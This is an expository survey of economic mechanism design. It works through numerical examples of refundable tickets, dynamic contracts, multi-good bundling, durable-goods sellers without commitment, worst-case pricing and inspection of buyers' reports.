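Most buyers know only part of what determines their value when they sign. A business traveler who books a flight a month ahead knows that he would be traveling for business, but not whether the meeting will take place. *Sequential Screening* (Courty and Li, 2000) studies a seller who asks buyers to choose a contract first and lets them decide whether to use it after they learn their values.

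Courty and Li's 1998 working paper illustrates this with airline tickets. Half the potential buyers are leisure travelers, who value a ticket at $600 for sure. The other half are business travelers, who are equally likely to value it at $1,000 or at nothing. Flying an extra passenger costs almost nothing.

If the airline waits to sell until each traveler knows his value, its most profitable price is $600. All the leisure travelers and half of the business travelers buy, so it earns $450 per potential buyer. Each business traveler expects a surplus of $200, because he has a 50% chance of valuing the ticket at $1,000 and buying it for $600.

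The airline can instead sell two kinds of ticket in advance, one for $600 with no refund and one for $1,000 with a full refund. A business traveler won't buy the first, because it is worth only $500 to him on average. He buys the second and returns it if his trip is canceled. The airline earns $600 from each leisure traveler and an average of $500 from each business traveler, which averages $550 per potential buyer. This is all the surplus the tickets create, so no traveler keeps a rent.

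The airline earns an average of about $733 per passenger who flies, 22 percent more than the $600 it would earn by waiting. Courty and Li put the profit at almost $800 per traveler, a gain of a third, but that is the simple average of the two ticket prices, and twice as many leisure travelers as business travelers end up flying.

The rent disappears here only because business trips are so uncertain. If each trip went ahead with probability 0.8, the nonrefundable ticket would be worth $800 to a business traveler, who would keep $200 by buying it for $600. To make him choose the refundable ticket instead, the airline would have to cut the refundable ticket's price to $750, which would also leave him $200 on average.

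| Chance that a business trip goes ahead | How the airline sells | Profit per potential buyer | Rent of each business traveler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Waits and charges $600 | $450 | $200 |
| 0.5 | Two tickets in advance | $550 | $0 |
| 0.8 | Waits and charges $600 | $540 | $320 |
| 0.8 | Two tickets in advance | $600 | $200 |

The rent follows a version of the two-type formula. Let k be the refund on the leisure ticket, and let G_L(v) and G_H(v) be the probabilities that a leisure traveler and a business traveler turn out to have a value of v or less. As long as business travelers are willing to take part, the airline must leave each of them

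R(k) = ∫ [G_L(v) − G_H(v)] dv, taken over all values v above k.

In the example with probability 0.8, this gives $200 for a ticket with no refund and $320 for one with a $600 refund. The $320 equals the rent when the airline waits, because a traveler who can get $600 back is in effect deciding at the last minute whether to pay $600.

A refund also affects who flies, because a traveler uses his ticket only if the trip is worth more to him than the refund. The efficient refund therefore equals the cost of carrying him. Courty and Li show that business travelers should get exactly this refund, so there is again "no distortion at the top". The airline distorts the leisure ticket to reduce the business travelers' rent.

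Whether the leisure refund should be above or below cost depends on how the two groups differ. If business travelers tend to have higher values, it should be above cost, so that some leisure travelers stay home even though they value the trip at more than it costs the airline. If business travelers have the same average value but are less certain of it, and flying is cheap, the leisure refund should often be below cost. Some leisure travelers then fly even though the trip is worth less to them than that cost. This is the opposite of the usual distortion. It makes sense because an inflexible ticket is least attractive to people who are unsure of their plans.

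The size of the distortion depends on how much a buyer can infer about his eventual value from his type at signing. Uncertainty that affects all buyers alike does not change it. *Revenue management by sequential screening* (Akan, Ata and Dana, 2015) adds buyers who learn their values at different times. A seller can then vary the deadline for returns as well as the size of the refund, though the deadline increases her profit only under certain conditions. An early deadline makes a cheap ticket less useful to a business traveler who learns of cancellations at the last minute.

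### Contracts that last for many periods

In *Dynamic Mechanism Design*, Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014) extend Myerson's rent formula to contracts of any length, in which the agent keeps learning and the principal keeps making decisions. They find that the agent's rent comes from what he knows when he signs the contract.

Suppose a buyer's value in each period is γ times his value in the period before, plus a random shock that he can't predict, where γ is between 0 and 1. If his first value is higher by 1, his value t periods later is higher by γᵗ. Pavan and colleagues call this number the impulse response. In Myerson's formula, the rent rises with the buyer's value at the rate Q, his chance of getting the good. Here it rises with his first value at the expected rate

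Q₀ + γQ₁ + γ²Q₂ + …,

where Qₜ is his chance of getting the good in period t (leaving out discounting). The shocks don't appear separately in this formula. The buyer knows nothing about them when he signs, so the seller can charge him in advance for whatever surplus they will bring him, just as she did with the entry fee.

The virtual value in period t is therefore

vₜ − γᵗ(1 − F(v₀))/f(v₀),

where v₀ is the buyer's first value and F is its distribution. Suppose v₀ is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the good costs nothing to make, and γ is ½. A buyer who starts at 60 then has a handicap of 40 in the first period, 20 in the second and 10 in the third. The seller can offer him the good at these prices in return for a fee at the start. A buyer who starts at 80 pays a larger fee and faces prices of 20, 10 and 5. For everyone, the prices fall toward cost as the first value becomes less relevant.

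If γ is 0, the distortion disappears after the first period, even though the buyer has new private information in every period. If γ is 1, the first value matters just as much in every later period, and the distortion never fades.

The impulse response also explains two earlier results that seemed to conflict. David Besanko found in 1985 that the distortion continues in every period when the type follows a process like the one above. Marco Battaglini found in 2005 that when a buyer's type can only be high or low, he gets the efficient amount forever once his type has been high. In Battaglini's model, a buyer who started low and later became high has the same prospects as one who was high from the beginning, so distorting his later purchases would no longer reduce the buyer's rent.

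An agent who learns his information over time is easier to keep honest than one who knows everything at the start, because he has to report each piece before he learns the next and so can't plan a series of lies around his future values. But each report can affect decisions in many later periods, so the simple test that Q never falls as the value rises is no longer enough. Pavan and colleagues replace it with a condition that, in effect, requires this only on average across periods and future types.

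Tian (2026), in *A Theory of Dynamic Mechanism Design with Endogenous Information and Hidden Actions*, extends the theory to agents who also act in secret, and whose actions affect what they and others learn later. The principal's payoff is still the total surplus less the agents' rents, even if their initial information is correlated. But she must now also give them a reason to take the right actions, and adjusting their virtual values alone doesn't account for the cost of doing so. The two problems together may reduce her payoff by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. Choosing the best disclosure rule for each period separately may not give her the best overall plan, because what an agent learns in one period changes what he does in the next.

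## Several goods: when a type is more than one number

Most of the models so far describe a buyer by a single number. If a shop sells tables and lamps, describing a buyer takes at least two numbers, his value for the table and his value for the lamp. Rochet and Stole (2003), in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening*, remark that economists have usually assumed a single number largely to make the problem solvable. With two or more numbers, Myerson's link between rent and allocation still holds, but his method for finding the best mechanism no longer works.

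Take one buyer and two goods that are worthless to the seller. The buyer values the goods at x and y, and both together at x + y.

### The allocation still determines the rent

The seller offers a menu. Each item on it gives the buyer good 1 with probability q₁ and good 2 with probability q₂, at a price p. The buyer chooses the item that is best for him, so his rent is

U(x, y) = the largest value of q₁x + q₂y − p on the menu.

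For each item, this expression is a plane over the possible values of x and y. The rent is the upper surface of all these planes, so it is convex, which means that its slope never decreases as we move along a straight line. As with one good, its slope in x is the probability that the buyer gets good 1.

Jean-Charles Rochet proved that the converse also holds. As Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias (2014) state the theorem in *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions*, buyers report honestly exactly when the rent is convex and its slopes are the probabilities of getting each good. With one good, this reduces to the rent formula and the rule that Q never falls.

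To find a type's rent, we can start from a type whose rent we know and add up the slopes along any path between them. Every path must give the same answer. This rules out some allocations even though the probability of getting each good never falls as the buyer's value for it rises. Suppose the buyer values good 1 at x and good 2 at y, both between 0 and 1, and the seller always hands over good 2 but hands over good 1 with probability y. If we go from (0, 0) to (1, 1) by raising x first, the rent grows by 0 and then by 1, for a total of 1. If we raise y first, it grows by 1 and then by another 1, for a total of 2. The totals differ, so no payments can make every type report truthfully.

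### Why there is no simple virtual value

With one good, virtual values let the seller choose the best allocation for each type separately. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, give two reasons why this fails with several goods. First, the probabilities of getting each good must be the slopes of a single rent function, so the seller can't choose them separately for each type. Second, infinitely many paths through the type space lead to each type, so she can write the average rent in infinitely many ways.

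The problem is hard with several goods because types no longer have an order. A virtual value depends on which types are higher, but a buyer with values (0.9, 0.1) is neither higher nor lower than one with values (0.3, 0.7). Which of them is tempted to imitate the other depends on the menu the seller is trying to find.

### Two goods with evenly spread values

Suppose the two values are independent and uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, so first-best welfare averages 1. If the seller prices the goods separately, she charges ½ for each and earns 0.5 on average.

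She could instead sell the two goods only as a bundle, at a price p. If p is at most 1, the buyer refuses with probability p²/2, so her expected revenue is p(1 − p²/2). The best price is √(2/3), or about 0.816, which gives her an expected revenue of about 0.544.

The optimal menu offers either good for ⅔ and both for (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862. It earns about 0.549.

| What the seller offers | Revenue | Rent | Loss |
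|---|---|---|---|
| Each good at ½ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Only the bundle, at 0.816 | 0.544 | 0.274 | 0.181 |
| Either good at ⅔, both at 0.862 | 0.549 | 0.255 | 0.196 |

Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias explain these prices by writing revenue in terms of the rent alone. A buyer pays the value of what he gets less his rent. Averaging this over all types and integrating by parts gives

revenue = ∫ U(1, y) dy + ∫ U(x, 1) dx − 3 ∬ U(x, y) dx dy,

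with every integral running from 0 to 1. The seller therefore wants the rent to be high for buyers with the top value for one of the goods and low for everyone else, but the rent can't rise faster than the slopes allow.

Suppose the seller cuts every price by a tiny amount ε. Each buyer who buys anything gains ε. Those with a top value all buy something, so the first two terms rise by 2ε in total, while the last term lowers her revenue by 3ε times the share of buyers who buy something. At the optimum these effects cancel, so that share must be two thirds. Now suppose she cuts only the price of good 1 on its own. The same reasoning shows that a third of buyers must value good 1 above that price, so the price is ⅔. The bundle price then follows from the condition that two thirds of buyers buy something.

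*A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) develops a more general approach based on small changes in the prices of bundles. This approach can show that no small price change would help, but proving that no other menu does better is much harder. Giannakopoulos and Koutsoupias proved this for their menus with up to six goods and conjecture that it holds for any number.

### How bundling reduces rents

In the example above, the bundle earns more than separate prices because it loses fewer sales, even though the rent rises slightly. The effect on rents is easier to see when separate prices lose no sales.

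Suppose the buyer's value for each of the two goods is spread evenly from 60 to 100. If the seller sells them separately, she charges 60 for each and always sells both. She earns 120, and the buyer keeps 40 on average. If she offers only the bundle, her best price is about 131.6, and the buyer sometimes declines. On average, she then earns 126.1, the buyer's rent falls to 28.5, and 5.4 of value is lost because some sales don't happen.

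Bundling works because a buyer with a high value for one good often has a lower value for the other, so his total value is easier to predict, relative to its size, than either value alone. Pernoud and Yang (2026), in *Bundling against Learning*, trace this idea to Adams and Yellen (1976). The effect is strongest when a high value for one good goes with a low value for the other. If the two values always add up to 160, the seller can charge 160 for the bundle and leave no rent, even though she doesn't know which good the buyer prefers.

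The gain from bundling also grows with the number of goods. With 100 independent goods, each worth between 0 and 1, separate prices earn 25 and leave a rent of 12.5. At a price of about 44.5, the whole collection sells 97 percent of the time, earning about 43 of the 50 available and leaving a rent of about 5.6. *Bounding the Optimal Revenue of Selling Multiple Goods* (2014) notes that the seller's share approaches 100 percent as the number of goods grows. The buyer still has private information about every good, but the seller needs to know only the total.

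### Excluded buyers and bunching

The bundle price of 131.6 excludes about 4 percent of buyers, although every buyer values both goods at 60 or more. With one such good, the seller excluded nobody. Raising its price from 60 to 61 would lose her one buyer in 40, and she would lose more revenue from that buyer than she would gain by charging the others 1 more. Raising the bundle price from 120 to 121 loses only one buyer in 3,200, because a buyer refuses only if both of his values are close to the minimum.

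Mark Armstrong showed in 1996 that, under broad conditions, sellers facing buyers with several characteristics exclude some of them. O'Brien (2026), in *Monopolist nonlinear pricing in a seller's market*, proves that the excluded share shrinks to zero as demand rises across the board. Likewise, if both values in the bundle example ran from 960 to 1,000, the bundle's best price would exclude only about 0.02 percent of buyers.

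O'Brien's model comes from Rochet and Choné, who extended Mussa and Rosen's problem to products with several qualities, such as a car's speed and comfort. Each customer buys at most one product, and his type is his taste for each quality. Rochet and Choné found that the best menu almost always involves bunching, where customers with different tastes buy the same product. A regular distribution is enough to prevent bunching when there is only one quality, but when there are several, bunching appears even for very regular distributions because the participation constraint conflicts with the requirement that the rent be convex. Rochet and Choné also developed sweeping, a method that extends ironing to several dimensions.

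Rochet and Choné's main example, which became the standard one, has two qualities and tastes spread evenly over a square. In their solution, customers with strong tastes each get a product designed for them, while those with weaker tastes have a limited choice. Twenty-five years later, McCann and Zhang (2023) proved in a comment on the paper that this solution contradicts itself. *A duality and free boundary approach to adverse selection* (2023) gives a corrected solution, in which a significant fraction of customers are bunched in a way that Rochet and Choné had overlooked. O'Brien reports that McCann, Cale Rankin and Zhang have since described all the bunching regions for the square.

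### Revenue that falls as values rise

With one good, a buyer with a higher value never pays less, so the seller's revenue can't fall when buyers come to value the good more. Hart and Reny (2015), in *Maximal revenue with multiple goods*, show that revenue can fall when there are two goods. In their example, the best menu prices good 1 at 1, good 2 at 2, and both together at 4. Indifferent buyers choose the more expensive option, which the seller can arrange with tiny discounts.

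| Values of goods 1 and 2 | Share of buyers | Buys | Pays | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | ¼ | Good 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | ¼ − α | Good 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 2 | α | Good 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | ½ | Both | 4 | 1 |

When α rises, some buyers who valued good 1 at 1 now value it at 2, and nothing else changes. These buyers switch from good 2 to the cheaper good 1, so the seller's revenue, 2.75 − α, falls.

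She can't fix this by changing the menu. If she charged more for good 1, she would lose the buyers who value each good at 1. She could sell both goods for 3 to buyers with values 2 and 2, but then the buyers with values 2 and 3, who are at least six times as common, would also pay 3 instead of 4. Hart and Reny prove that no menu does better as long as α is at most 1/12. (The seller must also be able to stop anyone from buying the goods in two separate purchases, which would cost only 3.)

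They also construct a more complicated example in which the two values are independent and have the same distribution. Revenue can't fall in this way if the best menu uses no lotteries and treats the goods symmetrically.

A seller might still prefer a menu on which buyers with higher values never pay less. *Monotonic Mechanisms for Selling Multiple Goods* (2022) shows that when the values are correlated, such menus can earn only a finite amount while the best menu earns infinite revenue. *Revenue Non-monotonicity in Matching Markets* (2026) finds that revenue can also fall as values rise in markets where prices are set to match supply and demand, though for a different reason.

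### Lotteries and long menus

A seller with one good and one buyer never needs a lottery to maximize revenue, but a seller with two goods may. Hart and Nisan (2012) discuss an example in *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*. The buyer's values for the two goods are independent, and each is 1, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3. The only optimal menu offers both goods for 4, or a half chance of getting one good of the buyer's choice for 1. It earns about 3.39 on average, compared with 3.33 from charging 2 for each good and 3.22 from selling only the bundle at 4.

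The lottery is for buyers with values 1 and 2, who won't pay 4 for the bundle. If the seller instead offered them their preferred good for 2, a buyer with values 1 and 4 would take that offer and keep a surplus of 2. A half chance of the good, priced at 1, is just as acceptable to the first buyer but gives the second a surplus of only 1, the same as buying the bundle. The seller degrades the cheaper item to protect the price of the more expensive one, as she did in the two-type menu.

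Even with two independent goods, the optimal menu for some distributions must include infinitely many lotteries. Pernoud and Yang cite results showing that almost any menu, slightly adjusted, is optimal for some distribution, so we can't expect optimal menus to share many simple features. With finitely many types, linear programming still works in principle. But even with only two possible values per good, the number of types doubles with each extra good, and the problem quickly becomes too large to solve exactly.

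### What simple schemes guarantee

Because optimal menus are so complicated, researchers have asked how much revenue a seller loses by using simple ones. Hart and Nisan proved that a seller who prices two goods separately always earns at least half of the optimal revenue if the buyer's values for them are independent, and at least 73 percent if the values also have the same distribution. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026) found in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions* that the exact minimum in the second case is about 78 percent.

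With many goods, selling each at its own price can earn much less than selling them as a bundle. Suppose the buyer's value for each good follows the equal-revenue distribution from 1 to 1,000. The seller earns 1 from each good sold separately, though the buyer values it at 7.9 on average. The total value of a bundle of enough such goods is nearly certain, so the seller can collect almost 7.9 per good.

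Selling only the bundle can do even worse. *A Bulow–Klemperer Theorem for Bundling and Improved Approximation Bounds for Simple Auctions* (Huang, 2026) gives an example with goods that are worth 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and otherwise nothing. Each good earns 1 on average when sold separately, so 100 of them earn 100. The bundle earns at most 4 on average, because its value depends mostly on whether the buyer wants one of the rare, valuable goods.

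Babaioff, Immorlica and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Simple and Approximately Optimal Mechanism for an Additive Buyer* that, when the values are independent, the better of separate prices and a single bundle price always earns at least a sixth of the optimal revenue, however many goods there are. Their proof separates each good's ordinary values from its rare, very high ones. Separate prices capture much of what the seller could earn from the high values. The ordinary values either add up to little compared with what separate prices earn, or have a total that is predictable enough for a bundle price to capture much of it.

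The guarantee had risen only slightly, to 19 percent, before the autumn of 2026. A group at Google then used a system of AI agents to prove a guarantee of 28 percent. Huang raised it to 38 percent with an entropy argument that ChatGPT developed after Huang suggested looking for other measures of variation. Giannakopoulos and Hahn reached 40 percent. They also constructed a case in which neither scheme earns more than about 46 percent, so the best possible guarantee lies between 40 and about 46 percent.

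These guarantees require independent values. Hart and Nisan note that when values are correlated, even the best menu without lotteries may earn only a negligible fraction of the optimum. Babaioff and colleagues show that the better of the two schemes can also fall far short of the optimum when there are several buyers. For independent values, *Artificial Currency and Separate Selling* (2026) describes a remedy that uses either separate sales or an efficient auction with a personal entry fee for each buyer. It proves a similar guarantee for the buyers' surplus when payments are destroyed instead of going to a seller.

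If the goods' values are independent and regularly distributed, selling only the bundle earns at least half the optimal revenue. Huang proves this by extending Bulow and Klemperer's theorem to show that a second-price auction of the whole bundle, with two bidders and no reserve, earns at least as much as the best menu for one buyer. For two goods whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the auction earns 0.767 and the best menu earns 0.549.

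This also sets a lower limit on how much of a single buyer's total value a seller must leave uncollected. The auction price is the lower of two independent total values, so on average it falls short of one buyer's total by half the average difference between the two. Rents and lost sales together must therefore come to at least that much under any menu. With two goods whose values are evenly spread, the limit is 0.233, and the best menu leaves 0.451 uncollected.

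## Sellers who cannot commit, do not know the distribution or can check the report

The sellers in earlier sections keep their promises, know the distribution of values, and usually can't check what the buyer says he would pay. A buyer tends to keep more rent when the seller can't commit, and less when she can check his report. If she is wrong about the distribution, his rent can rise or fall.

### A seller who can't refuse to sell

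Myerson's optimal auction sometimes leaves the seller with an unsold object that a buyer wants. In the 0-to-100 example, she charges a single buyer 50. If he refuses, she knows his value is below 50 and would like to offer the object again at 25. A buyer who expects this may refuse 50 even when the object is worth more to him.

Suppose she has two chances to sell, and both sides value a gain in the second period at 80 percent of the same gain in the first. Let w be the value at which a buyer is indifferent between paying the first price p and waiting. If he waits, the seller infers that his value is between 0 and w, and charges w/2. So

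w − p = 0.8(w − w/2),

which gives p = 0.6w. A first price of 50 therefore attracts only buyers with values above 83⅓. A buyer with value 80 would gain 30 by accepting it, but he prefers to wait for a price of 41⅔, which is worth 30⅔ to him today. The seller does best with a first price of 45, which makes w equal to 75.

| | First price | Second price | Revenue | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She can commit | 50 | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
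| She can't commit | 45 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 16.25 |

The seller earns less when she has more chances to sell. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) solves the same problem with 200 periods and a discount factor of 0.99, and finds an opening price of 11.5 and revenue of 5.8.

Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller of a durable good who can change her price often enough will sell almost at once, at a price close to the lowest value any buyer might have. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2021), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, study the case of two possible values. Suppose the object is worth 4 to the buyer with probability 0.9 and 3 otherwise. A seller who could commit would charge 4, earn 3.6 on average and leave no rent. Without commitment she earns about 3, and a high-value buyer keeps a rent of nearly 1.

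Economists have proved versions of the conjecture but also found many exceptions. Brzustowski and colleagues report that it can fail if there are only a few buyers, if new buyers keep arriving, or if the seller's marginal cost isn't constant. They add another exception, a contract that records the buyer's value without revealing it to the seller. Most high types buy immediately at a discount, and everyone else buys later, at a random time, for his full value. The seller may cancel the contract whenever she likes, but she would then lose the recorded values. After the first sales, so few high types remain that if she cancelled, she could do no better than sell to everyone left at 3. The contract earns her at least that much, so she keeps it. In our example, such a contract can earn about 3.04 when both sides are very patient. This small gain remains even as price changes become more frequent.

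A seller with many goods may do much better. Whitmeyer (2026), in *More Goods Means More Commitment*, supposes that the buyer's value for each good is independently low or high. If the number of goods is fixed and both sides become very patient, revenue per good falls to the low value. But if the number of goods grows fast enough relative to their patience, the seller gets almost the whole surplus. With values of 3 and 4 in the same proportions as before, she earns about 3 per good in the first case and about 3.9 in the second.

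If the seller sold each good separately for about 3, a patient buyer would lose little by waiting, so he would pay only slightly more than 3 per good to have everything today. When there are many goods, the seller can predict this premium almost exactly, so she can offer the whole collection today at a slightly higher price and be nearly certain that he accepts. This rules out any equilibrium in which the price per good stays low.

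Tim Groseclose and Alex Tabarrok tested the conjecture on e-books, which are durable, cheap to copy and hard to resell. They used the prices of books in the public domain to estimate marginal cost. Marginal Revolution's *A Beautiful Theory Falls to Ugly Data* (2026) reports that e-book prices start well above that cost and don't fall steadily, and that sales continue over many periods. Tabarrok thinks publishers can commit to a price. Groseclose prefers a model by Simon Board and Marek Pycia, in which readers who don't buy today choose another book or borrow from a library, and never return. The publisher then has no waiting customers to give her a reason to cut the price.

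### The ratchet effect

A seller who deals with the same buyer repeatedly is also tempted to raise her price. If the buyer accepts a high price today, she learns that his value is high and charges him more tomorrow.

Suppose a buyer can rent an object twice. His value is the same both times and is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and neither side discounts the future. A seller who commits to a price of 50 for each rental earns 50 in total on average. Without commitment, her best opening price is 30, and only buyers with values above 60 accept it. For the second rental, she charges those buyers 60 and everyone else 30. Her average revenue falls to 45, and the buyer's average total rent rises from 25 to 32.5.

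Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, add naive buyers, who accept any price below their value. With two periods, a few naive buyers can reduce revenue further, because a refusal is now stronger evidence of a low value. With no end date, naive buyers can instead raise revenue. Earlier work found an equilibrium in which the seller gives the good away every day, but that equilibrium breaks down once some buyers are naive. Patel and colleagues show that in other equilibria, under two mild conditions, the seller's revenue is within a constant factor of what she could earn with commitment.

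A high type may pose as a low type to avoid tougher terms later, which is called the ratchet effect. Suppose the seller from the two-type example, where a unit of quality is worth 3 or 4, serves the same buyer in two periods. Once she believes he is a low type, she has no reason to degrade his item, so she offers him the efficient quality 3 at a price of 9. A high type who posed as a low type in the first period therefore gains 3 in the second. To get him to reveal his type, she has to give him this 3 in advance by cutting the first-period price of the high-quality item. But a low type could then buy that item and buy nothing in the second period. To deter the low type, she raises the item's quality to 4.5, above the efficient level.

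| What the seller does | First period | Second period | Average profit | High type's rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to the best menu | 2 at 6, or 4 at 14 | The same | 10 | 4 |
| Gets buyers to reveal their types | 1.5 at 4.5, or 4.5 at 13.5 | 3 at 9 for low types, 4 at 16 for high types | 9.625 | 4.5 |
| Learns nothing in the first period | 3 at 9 for everyone | 2 at 6, or 4 at 14 | 9.5 | 5 |

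If the second period counts twice as much, for instance because it lasts twice as long, getting buyers to reveal their types becomes too expensive. The seller earns at most 12.5 by doing so, compared with 14.5 if she learns nothing in the first period.

In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985; journal version 1988), Laffont and Tirole study a regulator who sees a firm's costs but not its underlying efficiency or its effort. If the regulator could commit, she would offer the best one-period scheme twice and ignore what she learned in the first period. They assume she can't, because one government can't bind the next. They prove that when efficiency varies over a continuous range, no first-period scheme gets every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

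The proof considers firms that slightly understate or overstate their efficiency. A firm that understates it loses almost nothing in the first period, because its honest choice was already the best for that period, and earns a rent in the second period in proportion to the lie. To prevent this, the regulator must reward efficiency so generously in the first period that each firm would rather overstate its efficiency slightly, collect the reward and quit before the tougher terms of the second period. No scheme can therefore prevent both lies. When firms differ little in efficiency, the regulator does best to treat many types alike in the first period.

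### A seller who has the distribution wrong

A seller who uses the wrong distribution in Myerson's auction still gets honest reports, because a winner's own report never affects his price. The one exception Myerson notes is that buyers may have a reason to lie if they revise their values when they learn what others think and the seller misjudges the size of those revisions.

But the auction no longer maximizes revenue. Suppose the seller believes that a single buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and so charges 50.

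| True range of values | Price | Revenue | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 60 | 50 (her mistake) | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| 0 to 60 | 30 (the best price) | 15 | 7.5 |
| 0 to 200 | 50 (her mistake) | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| 0 to 200 | 100 (the best price) | 50 | 25 |

The buyer loses if she overestimates demand and gains if she underestimates it.

Robert Wilson, who had suggested the auction problem to Myerson, argued in 1987 that game theory should depend less on such shared knowledge. Bayrak and Bichler (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Auction Design with Deferred Inspection*, credit this criticism with starting research on robust mechanism design, the study of rules that work well across many possible distributions.

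One way for a seller to set a price without knowing the distribution is to use data. Suppose she knows only what one earlier buyer was willing to pay, and charges the next buyer that amount. If both values are drawn independently from the same regular distribution, she earns on average at least half of the best possible revenue. This follows from Bulow and Klemperer's theorem. In a second-price auction with two bidders, each bidder in effect faces a price equal to the other's value. On average, the two together pay at least as much as the best price would earn from one bidder, so each pays at least half of that. In the 0-to-100 example, this rule earns 16⅔ instead of 25, and the buyer's rent rises from 12.5 to 16⅔.

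A seller may also know a few facts about the distribution, such as what share of buyers have values above 25, 50 and 75. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) studies when she should ignore everything she has no beliefs about, and shows that she should do so when she has this kind of information. If a quarter of buyers fall in each of the four ranges, the worst case for her is that every buyer has the lowest value in his range. Her best price is then 50, which earns 25 on average, as it would under any other distribution that fits the facts.

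### Designing for the worst case

If the seller knows only the range of possible values and wants to maximize her worst-case revenue, she has to charge the lowest value in that range. The buyer then keeps the difference between his value and that price.

When the seller offers different qualities, this criterion doesn't determine what to offer the high type. In the two-type example, any menu that sells quality 3 to the low type for 9 guarantees her a profit of 4.5, if she earns at least that much from the high type. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst case, then the third-worst, and so on. The unique best menu is then the efficient one, with the highest prices at which each type still buys the quality meant for it. Here that means quality 3 at 9 and quality 4 at 13. The high type's rent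 is 3, compared with 2 under Mussa and Rosen's menu.

A seller whose first concern is low types won't give up profit on them to earn more from high types. For the same reason, Kambhampati's auctioneer always sells to a bidder with the highest value and never keeps the object to drive up the price.

The result doesn't extend to public goods such as street lighting, where a firm can't charge people extra for having high values if many people have them. The firm's worst cases then include some with many high-value people, and it refuses to build in other cases so it can charge these people more. In a large population, it is likely to build only if nearly everyone has a high value.

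A seller can instead try to guarantee herself a fraction of the first best. Suppose a buyer's value is between 1 and h. The seller charges 1 with probability 1/(1 + ln h), and otherwise charges a random price p between 1 and h, drawn with density proportional to 1/p. A buyer with value v then pays v/(1 + ln h) on average, so the seller collects the same fraction of every buyer's value. That fraction is 59 percent if h is 2, but only 18 percent if h is 100. No rule can guarantee more, because the fraction equals the share we found earlier for a seller who knows the distribution but faces the worst one.

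*Procurement without Priors* (Bergemann, Heumann and Morris, 2025) shows that a buyer of a divisible good can do better. Suppose an agency gets a benefit of 2√q from q units and knows nothing about its supplier's constant unit cost c. It offers to pay √q, half of its benefit, for whatever quantity the supplier chooses. The supplier delivers 1/(4c²) units, a quarter of the efficient quantity. For every c, the agency gets half of the first-best surplus of 1/c, the supplier gets a quarter, and a quarter is lost.

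More generally, if the benefit is q^σ/σ for some σ between 0 and 1, the agency should pay a fraction σ of it. This guarantees the agency a share of

σ^(σ/(1 − σ))

of the first-best surplus, which is always more than 1/e, or about 37 percent. Bergemann and colleagues prove that no other payment rule guarantees as much. They also find beliefs about costs for which this rule is, in the limit, the best one even for an agency that is sure of those beliefs.

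The guarantee is weaker if unit costs may rise with quantity. The agency's worst case is then a supplier whose first units cost nothing to produce. The efficient surplus is larger in that case, but the agency gets none of the increase. With a benefit of 2√q, the agency should pay about 41 percent of its benefit, which guarantees it 41 percent of the surplus. As σ approaches 1, this guarantee shrinks to zero.

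### Checking the buyer's report

A seller who can check a buyer's value for free before the sale can achieve the first best. Robert Townsend began the study of costly checks in 1979, using a model with a single agent who can make and receive payments.

In the earlier example, the object is worth 3 or 4 to the buyer with equal probability. Without checks, the seller charges 3 and leaves the high type a rent of 1. She could instead charge each buyer the value he reports and check one in four of those who report 3, keeping both the payment and the object if she catches a liar. A high type who lies then gains 1 with probability ¾ and loses 3 with probability ¼. He gains nothing on average, so he might as well report honestly and pay 4, which leaves him no rent. The seller earns 3.5 on average, less the cost of one check for every eight buyers, so checking raises her profit if each check costs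 less than 4.

If the seller can punish a liar only by refusing the sale, she has to check everyone who reports 3 to remove the rent, which is worthwhile only if a check costs less than 1. Either way, she must be able to commit to checking. Once every buyer is honest, each check wastes money, but if she stopped checking, buyers would soon start lying again.

In 2014 Elchanan Ben-Porath, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman studied a principal who wants to give a good to the agent with the highest type, without using payments. Every agent wants the good, so without checks all would exaggerate their types. The best rule names one favored agent and a threshold. If no other agent's report, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favored agent gets the good unchecked. Otherwise, the principal checks the agent with the highest report net of this cost and gives him the good if he told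 the truth.

Sometimes the principal can check a report only after the allocation. Bayrak and Bichler give the example of a franchisee whose sales the franchisor can later see in a shared computer system. They build on a 2024 model by Saeed Alaei and colleagues, in which the buyer pays his reported value as a deposit and receives the good with a probability that depends on his report. The seller later observes his true value at no cost and refunds part of the deposit if he was honest, and withholding this refund is the only way she can punish a lie.

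In Bayrak and Bichler's two-point example, the buyer's value is 100 with probability ¼ and 33⅓ with probability ¾, for a mean of 50. The seller can sell to everyone at 33⅓, which leaves the high type a rent of 66⅔. She can also sell to the high type for 100 and give the low type a one-in-three chance of the good, taking a deposit of 33⅓ from him and refunding all but 11.1. A high type who reported 33⅓ would lose the refund, so he would pay 33⅓ for a one-in-three chance of a good he values at 100, and gain nothing on average. Both methods earn the seller 33⅓ on average, but the second leaves the buyer no rent.

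These probabilities make the seller indifferent. If the high value has probability 0.3 instead, she earns 33⅓ without inspection and leaves an average rent of 20. Inspection raises her earnings to 37.8 and eliminates the rent.

When values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, inspection raises the seller's maximum revenue from 25 to about 38. Low-value buyers then keep nothing, but high-value buyers still earn a rent because they can give up the refund and still profit from reporting a lower value, if that report gives them a good enough chance of getting the object.

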